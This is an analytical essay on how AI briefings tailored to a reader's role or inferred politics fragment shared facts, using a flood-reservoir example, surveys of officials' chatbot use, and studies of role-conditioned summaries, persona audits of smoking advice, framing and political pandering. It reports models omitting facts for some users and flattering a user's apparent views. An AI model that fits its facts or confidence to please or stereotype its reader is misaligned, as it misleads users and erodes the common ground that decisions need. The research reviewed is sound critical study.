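# Epistemic fragmentation when each party receives a differently framed AI briefing

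## What a shared factual baseline is, and who now reads AI briefings

An AI briefing is a summary or explanation that an AI system writes for a particular reader who has to judge or decide something, such as a minister, a town councillor, a union negotiator or a citizen before an election. Since the system writes each briefing afresh, it can tailor the text to the reader, and two people who ask about the same matter can get different accounts of it. Epistemic fragmentation results when this goes so far that each person sees only the information aimed at them and cannot compare it with what others see. Tailoring is useful, but it makes it unclear how many facts people still share when they have to argue, bargain or vote with others who got a different briefing.

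### Ten findings and three briefings

Suppose a river agency publishes a report on a proposed flood reservoir above a town. The report has ten findings, all of them true:

1. The reservoir would cut the yearly chance of a flood in the town from 1 in 20 to 1 in 100.
2. It would protect 1,400 homes.
3. It would cost 90 million euros.
4. The town would pay a tenth of that.
5. The water would cover 300 hectares of farmland.
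6. Four farms would have to close.
7. The law provides compensation for lost land but not for lost income.
8. Construction would take seven years.
9. Restoring the old floodplain instead would protect about half as many homes for a third of the cost.
10. The flood estimates rest on rainfall projections that could be well off.

The town council, a farmers' union and the ministry that would pay most of the bill each ask an AI system for a briefing, and each briefing contains five of the report's ten findings. The council's briefing covers the flood risk, the homes, the total cost, the town's share and the building time. The union's covers the flood risk, the flooded land, the farm closures, the compensation rules and the floodplain. The ministry's covers the flood risk, the homes, the total cost, the floodplain and the doubtful rainfall projections. Together the briefings include all ten findings,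 but only the flood risk appears in all three.

This is a difference in fact selection, meaning which true facts a briefing includes and leaves out. Each choice is easy to defend, since a union has more use for the compensation rules than a ministry does, and a reader with ten minutes is better off with five findings that bear on her decision than with ten that mostly don't. But the council has not learned that four farms would close, and the union has not learned how many homes the reservoir would protect.

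Even the finding they all received can differ in expressed confidence, meaning how certain the briefing makes it sound. The council reads that the agency expects the yearly risk to fall to 1 in 100. The ministry reads that 1 in 100 is the agency's central estimate and depends on uncertain projections. Both sentences are true, but a council that plans around the first will be more surprised by a wet decade. Here the finding sounds more certain because the council's briefing omits a caveat, so selection and confidence overlap. Changing a verb from "suggests" to "shows" can have the same effect.

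Framing is the wording, order and emphasis that steer how a reader interprets facts. "The reservoir would cut the flood risk by four fifths" and "the town would still flood about once a century" describe the same forecast. Someone who wants the reservoir built would choose the first.

Sharing a fact can also mean more than one thing. The weakest sense is that everyone has received it. A stronger one is that everyone believes it, which does not follow: the union may read the agency's flood estimate and put it down to an agency that likes building reservoirs. Stronger again is common knowledge, where everyone knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The floodplain shows why the last step matters. The union and the ministry have each read that restoring it would be cheaper, and let us say both believe it. Neither knows that the other has read it. The ministry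 may hope the subject never comes up, while the union saves it for a late surprise. If an agency engineer reads the finding aloud with both of them in the room, neither side learns anything about the river, yet from then on neither can act as if the other had not heard. (Game theory has an exact account of why this changes what groups do.)

A shared factual baseline is the set of facts that all parties to a decision have been given, accept, and know the others have. The three tailored briefings leave almost no such baseline. Only one finding appeared in all three, and because no party has seen another's briefing, none can be sure the others received it.

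Parties can share a factual baseline and still want different things. The council and the union can both accept all ten findings, yet the council may vote for the reservoir because it gives 1,400 homes priority over four farms, while the union votes against it. They would then know what they disagree about and could look for a bargain, perhaps by adding compensation for lost income. But if the council has never heard of the closures, it will see the union's anger as obstruction.

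A shared baseline need not be neutral or complete. The example makes facts and values look easier to separate than they are, because somebody at the agency decided that farmland was worth counting and, say, fishing was not. A single report also leaves all its readers with the same gaps, whereas three separate briefings that drew on more sources might include an eleventh finding that the agency missed.

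### Where the idea of epistemic fragmentation comes from

The term "epistemic fragmentation" comes from work on advertising. In the 2021 paper *Epistemic fragmentation poses a threat to the governance of online targeting*, Milano, Mittelstadt and colleagues asked why regulators find targeted online ads hard to police. They start with the printed newspaper, where every reader sees the same ads and knows that other readers see them too. Readers of the online edition can't assume this, because the ads on the same page vary from person to person.

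The loss matters because advertising regulators have relied heavily on complaints, which come mostly from bystanders. A financial adviser might report a fraudulent tax scheme that would never have fooled her, or a teacher might report a fashion ad that plays on teenagers' worries about their bodies. They can do this only if they see ads that might hurt somebody else. Milano and colleagues use "personal context" to mean who a person is together with what content that person sees. Targeting hides each person's context from everyone else, so nobody can complain on another person's behalf.

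They add that the recipient is badly placed to notice. Their example is a car ad built on a sexist stereotype and shown only to people who agree with it, who will not object. Omissions are even harder to notice. Someone who never gets an ad for a well-paid job has no ad to complain about, and an explanation of why they saw other ads would not help.

This worry differs from the filter bubble, the hypothesis that personalised selection shows people mainly what fits their existing views. Milano and colleagues point out that a person could see a wide and balanced range of ads and still not know what anyone else is seeing. The same applies to briefings. The ministry's five findings include some for the reservoir and some against, so the ministry is not in a filter bubble, but it still does not know what the council has read.

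It is less clear how far the rest applies to AI briefings. Milano and colleagues say that the problem extends to other systems that filter and personalise information online, but they mostly assert this, and their argument about complaints is specific to ads. Their point about omissions seems to apply well. No one at the council will notice that a finding about farm closures has been left out if they never knew it existed, and the union, which would notice at once, does not see the council's briefing.

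Other parts transfer badly. People who see different ads do not normally sit down to bargain over them, whereas the council and the union will, and each has every reason to bring up the facts that help its case. There is also an agency report that anyone can open, and targeted ads have no such master copy. So the readers of briefings have two ways out that consumers lack, talking to each other and going back to the source. Whether they take them is an empirical matter. People often ask for a briefing precisely so as not to read the report. (Milano and colleagues' own remedy is to give people access to parts of one another's contexts.)

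### Who reads AI briefings now

The best single figure for officials comes from a Penta Group survey of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and the agencies. In it, 27% said that AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. According to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers*, that puts AI level with experts and web searches as a source. Six in ten use it at least daily. The most common purposes are background research on policies and issues (42%) and writing or editing statements, memos and reports (40%).

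Republicans are also more likely than Democrats to use AI daily (69% against 57%) and less likely to avoid it entirely in their daily work (5% against 13%). So the two parties already differ in how much of their information comes through AI, even before any system tailors its briefings.

In 2026 the office that runs the Senate's administration approved Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT for work with Senate data. The notice, reproduced in 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use*, lists "talking points and briefing material" among the routine tasks that Copilot can help with. Every Senate employee gets Copilot free, plus a licence for one of the other two. In 2023 the Senate allowed chatbots only for research and evaluation, or with non-sensitive data, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*.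 The policy behind the new approvals is not public.

House officials bought 6,000 Copilot licences in 2025, and roughly half are in use. The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, based on interviews with more than two dozen lawmakers and staff, gives examples of how people use such tools. Senator Tommy Tuberville talks to ChatGPT about Medicare and Medicaid on long drives across Alabama. Representative Mike Flood asked a chatbot where private equity firms were buying up single-family homes while he worked on a housing bill. One subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and help write questions for them. Most of the staff the reporters asked did not know the rules on AI use.

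Congressional offices vary in how much they use AI. In *Can Congress Use AI?* (Tews, 2026), Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that trains congressional staff, said that some members have banned AI outright while others have adopted it fully. Wilson also said that the House had approved Anthropic's Claude and the Senate had not. Aides in different offices may therefore have access to different tools and get different answers.

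A close comparison in Britain is Parlex, a government tool that searches parliamentary records and summarises the results with links to the originals. Ministers' private offices use it to prepare briefings and debates. The official record, *Parlex*, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in December 2025, gives about 400 registered pilot users in the civil service. It also documents that the language model receives the search results, the task and, if the user chooses to supply it, the user's role, so that the summary can be fitted to its reader.

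Parliament itself is moving more slowly. *Experimentation with and governance of use of AI within the UK Parliament* (Davies, 2026), a paper by a senior clerk of the House of Commons, describes trials in which AI summarises written evidence for House of Lords committees, and a target of 1,000 active Copilot users by April 2027. Luke Evans, a Conservative MP in the Copilot pilot, told PoliticsHome that summarising briefings was one of its purposes (*MPs Are Divided Over Whether They Should Use AI*). When AI summarises a briefing, it selects from material that the briefing's writer has already selected.

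Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, has said that he often spends one or two hours a day using a chatbot to structure his thoughts. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* reports that his ministry, answering the research group's freedom of information request, said he had not used chatbots in his function as minister. Both statements may be accurate, depending on what counts as part of that function. Preliminary data in the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Implementing AI in parliaments* show that 88% of parliaments report some use of AI, much of it informal and undeclared.

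Citizens lag behind officials in using AI, at least in the available surveys. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that 13% of eligible voters had used chatbots for political information around the 2024 British general election. Before the Scottish election of May 2026, around 10% of respondents had used AI to research parties, candidates or leaders or to check political claims, according to the University of Strathclyde's *More than one in 10 voters under 25 used AI*. The two surveys asked different questions of different populations, so comparing them can't show a trend.

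These figures show that decision-makers now read a good deal of AI-written background, but none of them measures how often the text is tailored to its reader. Better data exist on what politicians write. Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions* reports AI-assisted text in almost one in ten Swedish motions in 2025–26, up from close to none four years earlier. But a motion drafted with AI may rest on facts its author gathered without AI, and a speech may show no sign of the AI briefing behind it. Parallel Parliament's *Written Questions* (2026) records that the British government, asked in the House of Lords what share of its answers to written questions its staff research or draft with AI, replied that it does not collect the data.

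### What human briefers already did

Advisers have always tailored their briefings. Party researchers write for their party, lobbyists write for their client, and American intelligence briefers have long adapted the daily brief to the president's reading habits. AlgorithmWatch worries about chatbots in government but acknowledges that opacity, bias and unclear influence have always been risks there. So if AI briefings have changed something, the change must be more specific than tailoring.

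The expense of writing separate briefings is the most obvious possible reason that parties shared one. A human researcher who writes three versions of the reservoir briefing does about three times the work, so an organisation with one researcher circulates one paper. Some of the common ground between parties may therefore have been unintended. DSIT says Parlex cuts research from hours to minutes, though this is its own estimate and the evaluation is still under way. Davies says a query to one of Parliament's Copilot agents costs about a penny, and warns that pennies add up when agents run many queries. Even so, a version for every councillor would now cost less than printing the report.

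Low cost also has a benefit, because tailored advice used to be available only to those who could pay for staff. The farmers' union in the example might otherwise have had no briefing at all, and reading even five findings leaves it better prepared.

The council's and the union's researchers used to rely on different sources. Now both may ask the same model, and the whole Senate chooses among three approved products. These products could strengthen the baseline by giving everyone the same core of facts, or they could spread one skewed selection to all sides at once. AlgorithmWatch raises the second possibility, suggesting that an apparent consensus among officials may only reflect similar prompts to similar chatbots. Fragmentation requires the model's answer to change with the reader, and testing is needed to establish whether it does.

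A more interesting difference is that chatbots appear neutral. People usually know whom a lobbyist works for and discount the lobbyist's claims accordingly, but they may trust a chatbot more. *How are AI chatbots helping voters choose who to vote for* (Barron, 2026) reports a poll by the public relations firm MHP in which 23% of Britons said that AI gives a more accurate picture of political issues than the BBC, though a single question in a PR firm's poll is weak evidence.

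In one experiment, ChatGPT persuaded people less when they had been warned that it was biased against their party. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had ChatGPT try to talk 2,144 Americans out of an economic misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the conversation, some participants read that the model's training data leaned towards the party they opposed, and saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with one of that party's politicians. Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, 28% less. People who got that warning also wrote more and argued more with the model.

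So perceived neutrality accounts for some of the persuasive effect, but most of the effect remained when the model no longer seemed neutral. DiGiuseppe and Robison also instructed the model to persuade, which a briefing tool is not supposed to do. The advantage of seeming neutral may shrink as politicians of both American parties accuse chatbots of bias.

Product design also makes AI briefings look more neutral. The House's version of Copilot won't write attacks on parties or politicians, and Davies reports that a similar filter stopped a British MP from writing a newsletter. Such filters screen for advocacy. A briefing that included only five of ten true findings would presumably pass, because it contains no advocacy.

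A human adviser can be held to account afterwards. The Washington Post observes that a speechwriter can be summoned or fired, and a council that later hears about the farm closures can ask its researcher why they were missing. A chatbot can also produce an answer to that question, but it has no career at stake. The chat record could in principle make up for this, since it preserves the exact prompt and reply, which no one has for a conversation in a corridor, but outsiders seldom see one. AlgorithmWatch recounts that the British government released seven ChatGPT prompts by its technology secretary after a request from *New Scientist*, then rejected broader requests as "vexatious". Outsiders can see about as little of the personal context of an official who consults a chatbot as they can of a consumer who sees an ad.

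The last candidate, tailoring that the reader did not ask for, may have the least precedent. A lobbyist's client asks for the slant and pays for it. Parlex uses the user's role only if the user provides it, but in other cases it is less clear who asked for the tailoring. Some of the guidance and training that AlgorithmWatch examined encourages officials to add context to their prompts, for instance by saying that the text is for a particular minister. The official has then asked for a tailored answer, but the minister who reads it has not and probably never sees the prompt. Consumer chatbots that draw on earlier conversations may tailor answers without anyone asking. A council clerk who pastes in a whole email thread, signatures included, has revealed her employer and perhaps her politics, though she may have wanted only a shorter version.

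## How a reader's stated role changes which facts a briefing contains

Role conditioning means telling a model the reader's role, or letting it infer the role, so that it fits the output to that reader. For example, a clerk with a report of ten findings about a river might type "summarise this report for the farmers' union". The phrase "for the farmers' union" can change which findings the union reads, even though it adds no information about the river.

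### From a role to a missing fact

What happens to the text can be described in four steps, though a language model does not work through them one at a time. The prompt names a role, the model treats some material as more relevant to that role, it compresses the source to the length of a briefing, and material that ranked too low is left out. A briefing can therefore omit a fact without anyone asking it to. The union's briefing, for example, can leave out the 1,400 homes because the compensation rules took up the space.

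The two middle steps happen even when the prompt names no role. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) examined them by having 13 models summarise medical abstracts, sections of research papers and meeting transcripts in 200, 100, 50, 20 and 10 words, then checking which questions about the source each summary could still answer. For clinical trials, even the ten-word summaries kept the study's focus, but its design and the statistical significance of its results mostly appeared only in summaries of about 100 words or more.

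A model kept largely the same facts across repeated runs, but its choices correlated only weakly with human experts' priorities (0.24 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement). Physicians rated the importance of statistical results 5 out of 5, while the models' summaries implied a rating of about 2.5. A model's answers about which information is important are also a weak guide to what its summaries keep, with a correlation of only 0.33.

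The experts often disagreed with each other too, most of all on astrophysics papers, so there may be no correct ranking to judge a model against. Still, the tenth finding in the reservoir report, the warning about rainfall projections, is the report's closest equivalent to statistical significance. A short briefing would probably omit that warning well before it omitted the number of homes.

### Two hundred Swiss judgments

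*Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer, 2025) reports the most detailed experiment on roles. It used 200 German-language decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half in criminal law and half in private law. Two models, OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each summarised every decision four times, producing 1,600 summaries in total. In criminal cases, three prompts addressed the model as a judge, a prosecutor and a defence attorney respectively, and a fourth simply asked for a summary. In private law cases, attorneys for the plaintiff and the respondent replaced the prosecutor and the defence attorney.

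Other models then did the scoring, in this order:

1. Extraction. A model lists every legally relevant fact in the decision, such as the date of a contract, and leaves out legal conclusions such as "the defendant was negligent".
2. Favourability. A model labels each fact as favourable, unfavourable or neutral for one side, which is the defence in criminal cases and the plaintiff in private law.
3. Inclusion. A model checks whether each fact appears in the summary, in whatever words.
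4. Scoring. The tilt of a summary is the share of favourable facts it includes minus the share of unfavourable facts it includes.

For example, by a rough count, six of the ten findings on the reservoir help the union's case against it (the cost, the flooded land, the farm closures, the gap in compensation, the floodplain and the doubtful projections), two hurt that case (the lower flood risk and the protected homes), and two are neutral. The union's briefing included four of the six findings that help and one of the two that hurt. Its tilt is the difference between those shares, 67% minus 50%, or 0.17.

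In the Swiss experiment, the attorneys' summaries contained fewer of the facts than the judge's summaries or those with no role. Brevity can't explain this, because the defence summaries that o1 wrote averaged 670 words, twice as long as its no-role summaries of criminal cases (337 words). The model presumably used the extra space for argument, so a longer briefing does not necessarily contain more facts.

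The tilt was much smaller. The table gives the scores for criminal cases, where a positive score means a tilt towards the defence. Cho and colleagues used two evaluator models for the scoring and also scored expert-written summaries from a Swiss law blog.

| Summary | Facts, GPT-4o | Facts, DeepSeek | Legal reasoning, GPT-4o | Legal reasoning, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 0.047 | 0.048 | −0.044 | −0.061 |
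| Judge | 0.026 | 0.030 | −0.071 | −0.097 |
| Prosecutor | 0.001 | 0.019 | −0.093 | −0.105 |
| Defence attorney | 0.012 | 0.041 | −0.025 | −0.036 |
| Law blog | 0.012 | 0.041 | −0.037 | −0.062 |

If a decision contained 50 facts that help the defence and 50 that hurt it, a summary with a tilt of 0.04 would include two more helpful facts than harmful ones. The tilt in facts differed between defence and prosecution by only one or two points in a hundred, less than the scores typically varied with the models used. The gap in legal reasoning was wider, at about seven points. In private law, the two attorneys' summaries differed by about two points in facts, and the evaluators disagreed about which side's summaries tilted further in reasoning.

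### What the Swiss prompts asked for

Cho and colleagues conclude that the models mirror motivated reasoning, the human habit of reading evidence to suit one's own side, but their prompts make this hard to establish. For the defence, they asked for legal arguments that would help the client, then for facts to support those arguments, and then for answers to whatever the prosecution might say, so a balanced summary would have gone against the instructions. They report that the tilt appeared even with balancing instructions, but the attorneys' prompts mention the other side's arguments only as something to rebut.

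The judge and the prosecutor make a fairer comparison because their prompts have the same structure and both ask for even-handedness. The judge must be impartial, and the prosecutor must look for evidence on both sides. Their summaries differed by one to three points on every score in the table. If this is the effect of a role without a request for advocacy, it is small. The attorneys' prompts are closer to "summarise what helps the farmers' union" than to the milder "summarise this for the farmers' union".

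The no-role summaries also fit the paper's interpretation poorly, because on facts they leaned further towards the defence than the summaries for the defence attorney did. Cho and colleagues suggest that an untailored summary may implicitly side with whoever is seeking relief or fighting charges, but the difference could also be noise. The summaries for the law blog, which the experiment treats as neutral, are another poor fit, since their fact scores match the defence attorney's to three decimal places.

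In a preliminary test, OpenAI's o3-mini gave o1's summaries a separate bias score from 0 to 10, based on what they left out compared with the blog. The judge's summaries averaged 6.5, the prosecutor's about 0.15 more, and the attorneys' about half a point more. Since the judge's role is impartial, the 6.5 average suggests that the scale mostly measures departures from the blog's choice of points. The scoring prompt also described each summary as supporting a particular role, which may have raised the scores.

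Three people with Swiss legal training checked ten of the cases, reading nine summaries of each. They too found fewer key facts in the attorneys' summaries, but they found a far bigger difference in favourability than the counting had shown. They judged all of o1's defence summaries to favour the defence, against fewer than a fifth of its prosecutor summaries. This difference may come from framing, meaning how the summaries worded and ordered the facts they shared, or the raters may have recognised which summaries were defence briefs. Ten cases is a very small sample, and the confidence intervals for the raters' agreement on facts and reasoning run from below zero to about 0.9.

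So there is decent evidence that a model asked to write for an advocate includes fewer facts and argues more, and much weaker evidence that it hides the inconvenient ones. Cho and colleagues warn that models will start to do this unasked once they infer a user's role from earlier conversations, but they did not test that. (Models may also adjust to a reader's apparent politics, which is a separate body of evidence.)

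### Twelve smokers with the same questions

In a persona audit, researchers ask a model the same question under different invented user identities and compare the answers. This is closer to ordinary use because nobody tells the model to take a side. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) asked six models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI four questions about quitting smoking. Each question followed a line or two introducing the user, such as a 40-year-old office manager with no medical background. The twelve personas covered four ages (16, 21, 40 and 68) and three levels of claimed expertise.

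The study collected 2,880 responses over two rounds, with five repeats of each condition. In the second round, a system prompt set a minimum standard for factual content. The results here come from the 1,440 responses without that prompt. A program searched each one for seven kinds of fact: nicotine replacement, prescription medicines, behavioural therapy, withdrawal symptoms, health risks, quit-lines and stopping cold turkey.

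Every model included prescription medicines least often in its answers to teenagers. Depending on the model, the rate for teenagers was 32 to 67 percentage points below that of the age group with the highest rate. GPT-5.5 had the largest gap, with the medicines mentioned in 22% of answers to teenagers and 88% of answers to the two oldest groups. The total number of facts varied much less with age, by at most 0.68 out of seven.

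Five of the six models gave self-described experts fewer facts than novices. Claude Sonnet gave novices 4.17 facts on average and experts 2.74. In one example, a lung specialist who secretly smoked got two of the seven facts, along with remarks about the shame healthcare workers feel about smoking, while a teenage novice got three. GPT-5.5, the exception, gave experts slightly more facts than novices (4.92 against 4.72).

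Some designers would call this good service. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026), a paper on chatbots that adapt to a user's proficiency, describes experts as wanting dense answers that open with the conclusion and skip the basics. But if the expert answers had packed the same content into denser prose, they should have been shorter than the novices' answers. In the Claude models, where the pattern was strongest, the two were about the same length, so the space in the expert answers evidently went to something other than the seven facts.

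The audit can't show that expertise itself made the difference, because the expert personas also had different jobs and smoking histories from the novices. Yousefi and colleagues describe their results only as differences between scenarios. They also had no human readers check the word search.

Experts do not always get less information. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) found that earlier models performed worse for users with less education or weaker English, and that Claude withheld information from less educated users more often. Even in the smoking audit, novices were worse off in one respect, because all six models referred them to a doctor or another authority more often than they referred experts. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 69% of its answers to novices and 26% of those to experts.

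Giving everyone the same model does not remove such differences. *Comparative Evaluation of Five Large Language Models for Orthodontic Patient Communication* (Allaf, Özcan and Özuğur, 2026) reports a pilot in which five models explained dental problems to an engineer, a healthcare worker and an adult with no technical education. Orthodontists rated the quality of the answers, and the intended reader affected the ratings slightly more than the choice of model did. Both effects were small, and the ratings do not show which facts each answer contained.

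### When a difference is justified

For individual advice, a sensible test is whether the right answer differs between two readers. For the teenagers, it partly does. US regulators have not approved the prescription medicines for adolescents, and the expert panel that issues US guidance on prevention does not recommend them at that age. But the panel's reason is a lack of evidence, and a recent trial found that one of the drugs, varenicline, helped people aged 16 to 25 stop vaping. Yousefi and colleagues argue that a chatbot can name a medicine to a 16-year-old and explain why it isn't recommending it. Their word search doesn't distinguish recommendations from warnings, so the gap may partly reflect sound medical advice as well as omitted information.

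Varying the answers for experts has no such justification, because the same guidance applies to a lung specialist and an office manager. The guidance does change for pregnancy, when it advises against these drugs. But on the one question of the four about quitting while pregnant, the models still named prescription medicines in 62% to 90% of answers, about as often as for other users.

Tailoring can help people understand what they read. In *ReLay*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) had 50 lay people read three expert-written summaries of medical reviews, then three that an AI personalised for them after they had asked a chatbot at least three questions. The participants answered comprehension questions better after the personalised summaries and rated them higher. Some of the gain may come from having asked questions, or from the order, since the expert-written summaries always came first.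 Chan and colleagues also tested several ways of personalising and found that these could add false statements and reinforce a reader's biases. Still, a tailored briefing with fewer facts may well leave a reader better informed if they understand those facts better.

A briefing for a shared decision should include what the other parties need the reader to know, as well as what is relevant to the reader. Whether a smoker hears about varenicline matters mainly to the smoker, but the council's vote also affects the farmers. The closure of four farms has little bearing on the council's budget or its flood defences, so a system that selects facts by relevance to the council could reasonably omit it. Yet the closure is the main reason the union objects, and the council can't understand the objection without knowing about it. A prompt that names only the reader gives the model little indication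 that it should include such facts.

### Summaries for no one in particular

Dropping the role and giving everyone the same summary removes differences between readers, but the summary can still be slanted. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) examined 15,499 summaries that 27 systems wrote of BBC articles, none tailored to a particular reader. In one case, the human-written summary reported a study finding that shops in South Africa had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. One system's summary of the same article reported that a "growing scandal" had hit the country.

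Three GPT models voted on whether each summary was framed, meaning that it pushed one interpretation of the event. An expert in framing also labelled 320 of the summaries, and these labels agreed reasonably well with the models' votes (a kappa of 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). By this measure, human writers framed about 31% of their summaries on health and science and 53% on politics. Larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude often exceeded both figures. Models with extra training on the BBC's summaries framed less, so the tendency depends at least partly on training.

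These rates are less precise than they look. To correct for the voters' mistakes, Pastorino and Moosavi count every summary with a "framed" verdict as 0.78 and every other summary as 0.16, so no system could score outside that range. They based the correction only on machine-written summaries, so it may not suit the human-written ones. One-sentence summaries are also an extreme case, and many of the systems are old. Pastorino and Moosavi record whether a summary has a slant, but not whom it favours.

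Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, found that four small or older models changed the sentiment of the source in about 22% of summaries. In summaries of news interviews, the most common change was from negative to neutral. Such a change would turn "four farms would have to close" into something like "some farms would be affected". About 6% of the summaries also followed the beginning of the source noticeably more closely than its middle, so the order in which the river agency lists its findings could affect what readers learn.

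People who read the same untailored summary at least get the same slant and can discuss it, but they have no second version to compare it with.

### How much the readers still share

Small omissions can leave readers with few findings in common. Suppose each briefing on the reservoir includes seven of the ten findings. Each reader misses three, so three readers could miss as many as nine between them and have only one in common. Four readers could miss all ten and have none in common, even though each has read most of the findings.

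That is the worst case. If each briefing's seven findings were instead chosen at random, independently of the other briefings, any given finding would have a 0.7 chance of appearing in each briefing and a 0.7^n chance of appearing in all n.

| Readers | Fewest findings in common | Expected with random selection | Most in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4.9 (49%) | 7 |
| 3 | 1 | 3.4 (34%) | 7 |
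| 4 | 0 | 2.4 (24%) | 7 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.7 (17%) | 7 |

The random figures are best read as a reference point, because real models do not choose findings at random. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* found that models make similar choices from one run to the next and keep the most basic points even in very short summaries. If four of the ten findings were always included and only the other three places were filled at random, three readers would share 4.75 findings on average and five readers 4.2. Opposed roles would instead reduce the overlap, moving it towards the worst case.

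Overlap can be measured simply as the number of findings that appear in every briefing divided by the number in the source. The three original reservoir briefings contain five findings each and have only one of the source's ten in common, so their overlap is 10%, close to the 12.5% expected from random selection. Computing overlap for each pair is also useful, because one unusual briefing can lower the whole group's score. The council and ministry briefings share 30% of the source's findings, and the union and ministry briefings share 20%. The council and the union most need to talk to each other, but their briefings share only 10%.

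The published experiments mostly report how many facts each reader gets, which gives only an upper limit on how many facts two readers share. Claude Sonnet gave experts 2.74 of the seven smoking facts on average, so an expert and a novice could have at most 39% of them in common on average. When an experiment reports how often a single fact appears, we can estimate how often two readers will both see it. If GPT-5.5's answers vary independently, a 16-year-old and a 40-year-old will both read about prescription medicines 19% of the time (0.22 × 0.88), and two 40-year-olds will 77% of the time.

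Standard quality scores would not reveal these differences. *Information Satisfaction* (2026) tested the usual metrics for summaries and found that nearly all of them either did not change or moved in the wrong direction when a text was rewritten for a different audience. Adding the reader's role to the metric did not reliably fix this.

A tester could separate the effect of roles from that of brevity by requesting the same briefing several times with no role, computing the overlap, and seeing how far it falls when roles are added. Even then, the overlap measures only what readers have received, not whether they believe it or know that others have it too. It also counts all findings equally. A council and a union that shared everything except the farm closures would score 90% and still misunderstand each other, so a tester should list beforehand the findings on which each party's position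 depends and report the overlap on those separately.

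## How a model adjusts sources and confidence to a reader's apparent politics

A clerk who asks for a summary "for the farmers' union" knows that the briefing will be tailored to the union, whereas a reader's politics usually influences an answer less openly. Few people tell a chatbot how they vote, but their wording, earlier questions and stored data can reveal it. The effect can also be harder to notice than a missing finding. The model may recommend different newspapers to different readers, or it may answer one reader's question about a false claim with a flat "no" and tell another that investigators found no credible evidence for it.

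### How a model can infer a reader's politics

A reader's wording is the simplest clue to their politics. American conservatives are more likely to say "illegal immigrant" and "death tax", and liberals "undocumented worker" and "estate tax". *AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026) lists 60 such pairs. A language model has learned from text in which these phrases appear alongside other conservative or liberal opinions, so one phrase makes the associated opinions more likely in the reply. This can happen without the model producing the label "conservative".

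Earlier turns have the same effect, because the model writes each reply as a continuation of the whole conversation. Memory extends this across conversations. According to *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a study from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, ChatGPT's memory draws on past chats to tailor later answers, even when the user never asked it to remember anything. With memory off, the model can often still see the user's name, rough location and usage data.

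ChatGPT's memory may store a Democrat's opinions more readily than a Republican's. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tried to get each set of opinions into the memory of a new account just by chatting. ChatGPT stored support for abortion rights after eight messages and support for diversity programmes after one. It had still not stored opposition to diversity programmes after 20 messages or worries about vaccination after 10, so the researchers had to tell it to remember them.

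### Why training rewards agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to fit its answer to what the user seems to believe or want. The usual explanation is that models learn it in training. To turn a text predictor into an assistant, developers show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and train the model to produce answers like the preferred ones. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so this training also teaches the model to agree, even if nobody intends it to. Zanoni Dias, a computer scientist at the Brazilian university UNICAMP, says it is "difficult to distinguish between pleasing the user and providing a correct answer" (La Banca, 2026, *Artificial intelligence acts as an 'ideological chameleon' and may deepen political polarization*).

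That account is plausible but probably incomplete. Bisbee and colleagues found that ChatGPT recommended health-food restaurants to a far-left user much more often than to anyone else. It is hard to see how that would have earned approval in training. A stereotype learned from the training text seems a likelier cause, and Bisbee and colleagues also suggest it.

Knowing about the flattery only partly helps a reader. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, a paper in economic theory, models an AI that weighs both accuracy and how well off its user feels. A sophisticated user can subtract the predictable slant but still learns less, because the advice varies less with the facts, just as a thermometer that barely moves is harder to correct than one that always reads two degrees high. A user who doesn't expect the slant mistakes it for information.

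### Five personas in three tones

Bisbee and colleagues tested ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and xAI's Grok in early 2026. They used another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, instead of human volunteers to play five Americans: a right-wing populist, a mainstream conservative, a centrist, a mainstream liberal and an anti-establishment progressive. Each persona used one of three tones (cranky, curious or sympathetic), and the researchers ran each of the fifteen combinations 100 times.

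The personas never stated their politics. They argued about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety in short messages, like social media posts, and tried to persuade the chatbot. A persona ended the conversation with one codeword if it judged that it had persuaded the chatbot, and with another if it judged that it never would.

Then, in the same session, the researchers asked the chatbot six factual questions, worded the same way for every persona. For three of them, the chatbot had to rate from 0 to 100 how confident we can be that global warming is man-made, that the 2020 elections were secure, and that vaccines don't cause autism. It had to answer the other three in words. Since the questions were identical, any systematic difference in the answers had to come from the earlier conversation.

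ChatGPT and Grok both recommended different news outlets to liberal and conservative personas, though Grok's choices leaned further right overall. The two conservative personas received 95% of Grok's recommendations for outlets that the ratings site AllSides places on the right, and the two liberal personas received 81% of its recommendations for outlets on the left. Grok spread its recommendations for centrist outlets most evenly, with 11% going to the far-left persona and 18% to 25% to each of the other four.

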